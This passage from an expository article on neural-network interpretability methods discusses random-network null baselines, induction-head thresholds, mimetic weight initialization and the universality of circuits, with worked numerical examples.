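Korznikov and colleagues also found that good reconstruction didn't guarantee the right features in artificial data, where they knew the true features. They made the data by combining 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, using some much more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

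### What a null baseline rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions with a standard analysis. The paper lists similar results in interpretability. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from maps of important pixels, classifiers trained on activations, and methods that search for circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a computation.

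The proposed remedy is a statistical test that compares the trained network with $B$ networks that lack the learned computation. Researchers run the same analysis on all of them and count how many of the $B$ networks score at least as high as the trained one. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 comparison networks are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible. For classifiers trained on activations, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

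The result depends on which properties of the trained network the comparison networks keep. Besides full randomization, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting single blocks, rotating the activations at random, and using partly trained checkpoints. Shuffling the weights would be another option. Even ordinary random networks favour certain tokens, so they are not a neutral baseline. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares language models with recordings of human brain activity and uses random-weight models to measure what training adds. These models show how well the architecture, tokenizer and a fitted readout predict the recordings without training. To measure what the content of the training data adds, the paper compares models trained in the same way on children's stories and on code.

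An explanation can beat a null baseline without being the right one. If two circuits in a network are each enough to produce a behaviour, an analysis that finds only one will still pass the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as the deeper problem because better statistics alone cannot solve it. The paper also argues that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies even if they are not called that. This is its response to researchers who expect better methods to fix these failures one by one.

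### A graded comparison for induction heads

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* counts a head as an induction head only if its score exceeds the 99th percentile among heads in untrained models, so the count has a built-in null baseline. The score is the extra attention that a head gives, when a sequence repeats, to the token just after the earlier copy of the current token.

Lee and colleagues tested four models trained on automata and four untrained ones, using 256 sequences at each of five lengths between 16 and 96 tokens. Each model has 768 heads (24 layers of 32), so the 22-fold increase they found means about 170 heads per model.

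That is a large difference, but the threshold may be low. Heads with ordinary random weights spread their attention almost evenly, and repetition barely changes that pattern, so a head could pass with only a modest preference for the right position.

A head with mimetic weights could develop such a preference without any training. Suppose the sequence contains X A B and later X A again, with perpendicular token vectors of length 1. In the first layer, each token splits its attention equally between itself and the token before it, and the value-projection product is 0.4 times the identity. This turns B into $1.2B+0.2A$ and the later A into $1.2A+0.2X$. If the second layer's query-key product is the identity, the later A gives B a score of $1.2\times0.2=0.24$, compared with 0 for an unrelated token. In a sequence of about 100 tokens, the repetition raises B's share of the attention from 1.0%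 to 1.2%.

This is not a working induction head, since the earlier A gets a score of 1.48. If all the scores were several times larger, the earlier A would take most of the attention and B's share would fall. If the value-projection diagonal were negative, as in the vision recipe, B's score would be −0.16. The effect of mimetic weights on this probe therefore depends on their signs and scale, and only measurement would show how large it is.

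The experiments with copied statistics suggest doing this in stages, with the same probe and a separate threshold from each kind of comparison network.

| Comparison network | What it shares with the trained network | What a trained head shows by exceeding its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random weights | Architecture and tokenizer | Training changed how the head responds to repetition |
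| Weights with matched statistics | Also the mean and spread of each matrix | The change is more than an effect of scale |
| Mimetic weights at the trained scale | Also the correlations between queries and keys and between values and projections | The head does more than match similar tokens |

The trained network is the last stage, and its heads are the ones researchers want to explain. These comparisons are a proposal, and Lee and colleagues ran only the one in the first row. The second row matters because larger query and key matrices concentrate attention on fewer tokens. This makes scores vary more between heads, which raises the 99th percentile even if no head has learned anything.

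Many of the 170 heads would probably pass all three thresholds, since neither matched averages nor the mimetic recipe recovered much of the benefit of training on automata. Local attention in a small vision transformer might not pass the third, because the recipe builds it in at initialization. Failing would mean that the pattern is too generic to be evidence of a specific learned computation. Local attention would still be useful to the network, which is why the recipe helps vision transformers.

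### Traces of the starting point

A structured initialization can also change the network that training produces. When Trockman and Kolter trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from their initialization, the attention maps in its early layers resembled those of the ImageNet-pretrained model. The maps in its later layers looked more like those of a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 from an ordinary initialization. The network therefore seems to do less of the broadcasting found in the pretrained model's last layers, which send the same information to every token.

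The recipe probably did not suppress the broadcasting, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had similar late layers. The early layers are better evidence that the recipe had a lasting effect, since they look like those of a model trained on far more images. However, the comparison uses only plots of three layers for a single batch of images, without a measure of similarity.

The contrast is sharper in the language models of Lee and colleagues. They measured how far back each layer attends on average, weighting each distance by the attention it receives. A model that started from random weights and trained on text attended broadly in its early layers and more locally from about layer 15 on. A model first trained on automata did the opposite, even after the same training on text.

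Average distance can be misleading, though. At the last of 1,000 tokens, a head that puts 30% of its attention on the first token has an average distance of about 300, even if the rest goes to immediate neighbours. Trained language models often attend heavily to the first token, so the reversal could partly reflect which layers have this habit. The starting point here was also a set of trained weights rather than a simple formula.

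Garbers and Oh used formulas. The differences that remained after training in their models had little effect on perplexity, so networks can apparently perform about equally well with visibly different weight statistics.

These results bear on the claim that circuits are universal, meaning that different networks trained on similar data develop the same internal mechanisms. Researchers usually test this by training networks from several random seeds. But each seed draws starting weights from the same distribution, so whatever that distribution encourages will recur in every run. The evidence for universality would be much stronger if the same circuit developed in networks started from uncorrelated weights, mimetic weights and weights from an unrelated task.

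The reversed attention distances suggest that at least the layout of a language model is not universal in this sense. The mechanisms may still be universal, because two networks could have the same circuits at different depths. Lee and colleagues did not report how many induction heads the models trained only on text had.

### How much a simple pattern explains

The success of simple starting patterns could be good news for interpretability. An attention layer in ViT-Tiny has about 147,000 weights, and the mimetic recipe sets their starting values with four constants and random noise. On CIFAR-10, a network that started this way did as well as one that started from the pretrained attention weights. Nearly all the detail in the trained weights was therefore unnecessary as a starting point for that task, and the part that mattered is easy to describe. Similar patches attend to each other, especially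 nearby ones, and each patch subtracts some of what it attends to. Researchers don't need to find meaning in the rest to explain why the trained weights are a good starting point.

The opposing view is that such patterns explain only what was already easy to understand, such as that similar tokens attend to each other or that image filters detect edges. The harder questions are why a model gave a particular answer and what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. These questions are most pressing for language models, where the simple patterns recovered almost none of the benefit of synthetic pretraining. The latents that remain after randomization also tend to be uninteresting ones that respond to a single word.

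The evidence favours the optimistic view for small vision models and the sceptical one for language models. In both cases, though, a good starting pattern describes where a network began and not necessarily what it computes after training. Researchers could test this directly by splitting a trained query-key product into the generic pattern and a remainder, for example

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}=0.7\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.1\\0.4&-0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

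and deleting each part in turn. If the network works nearly as well without the remainder, the simple description is a good account of that head. If it fails, whatever the head has learned is in the part that the formula leaves to chance.
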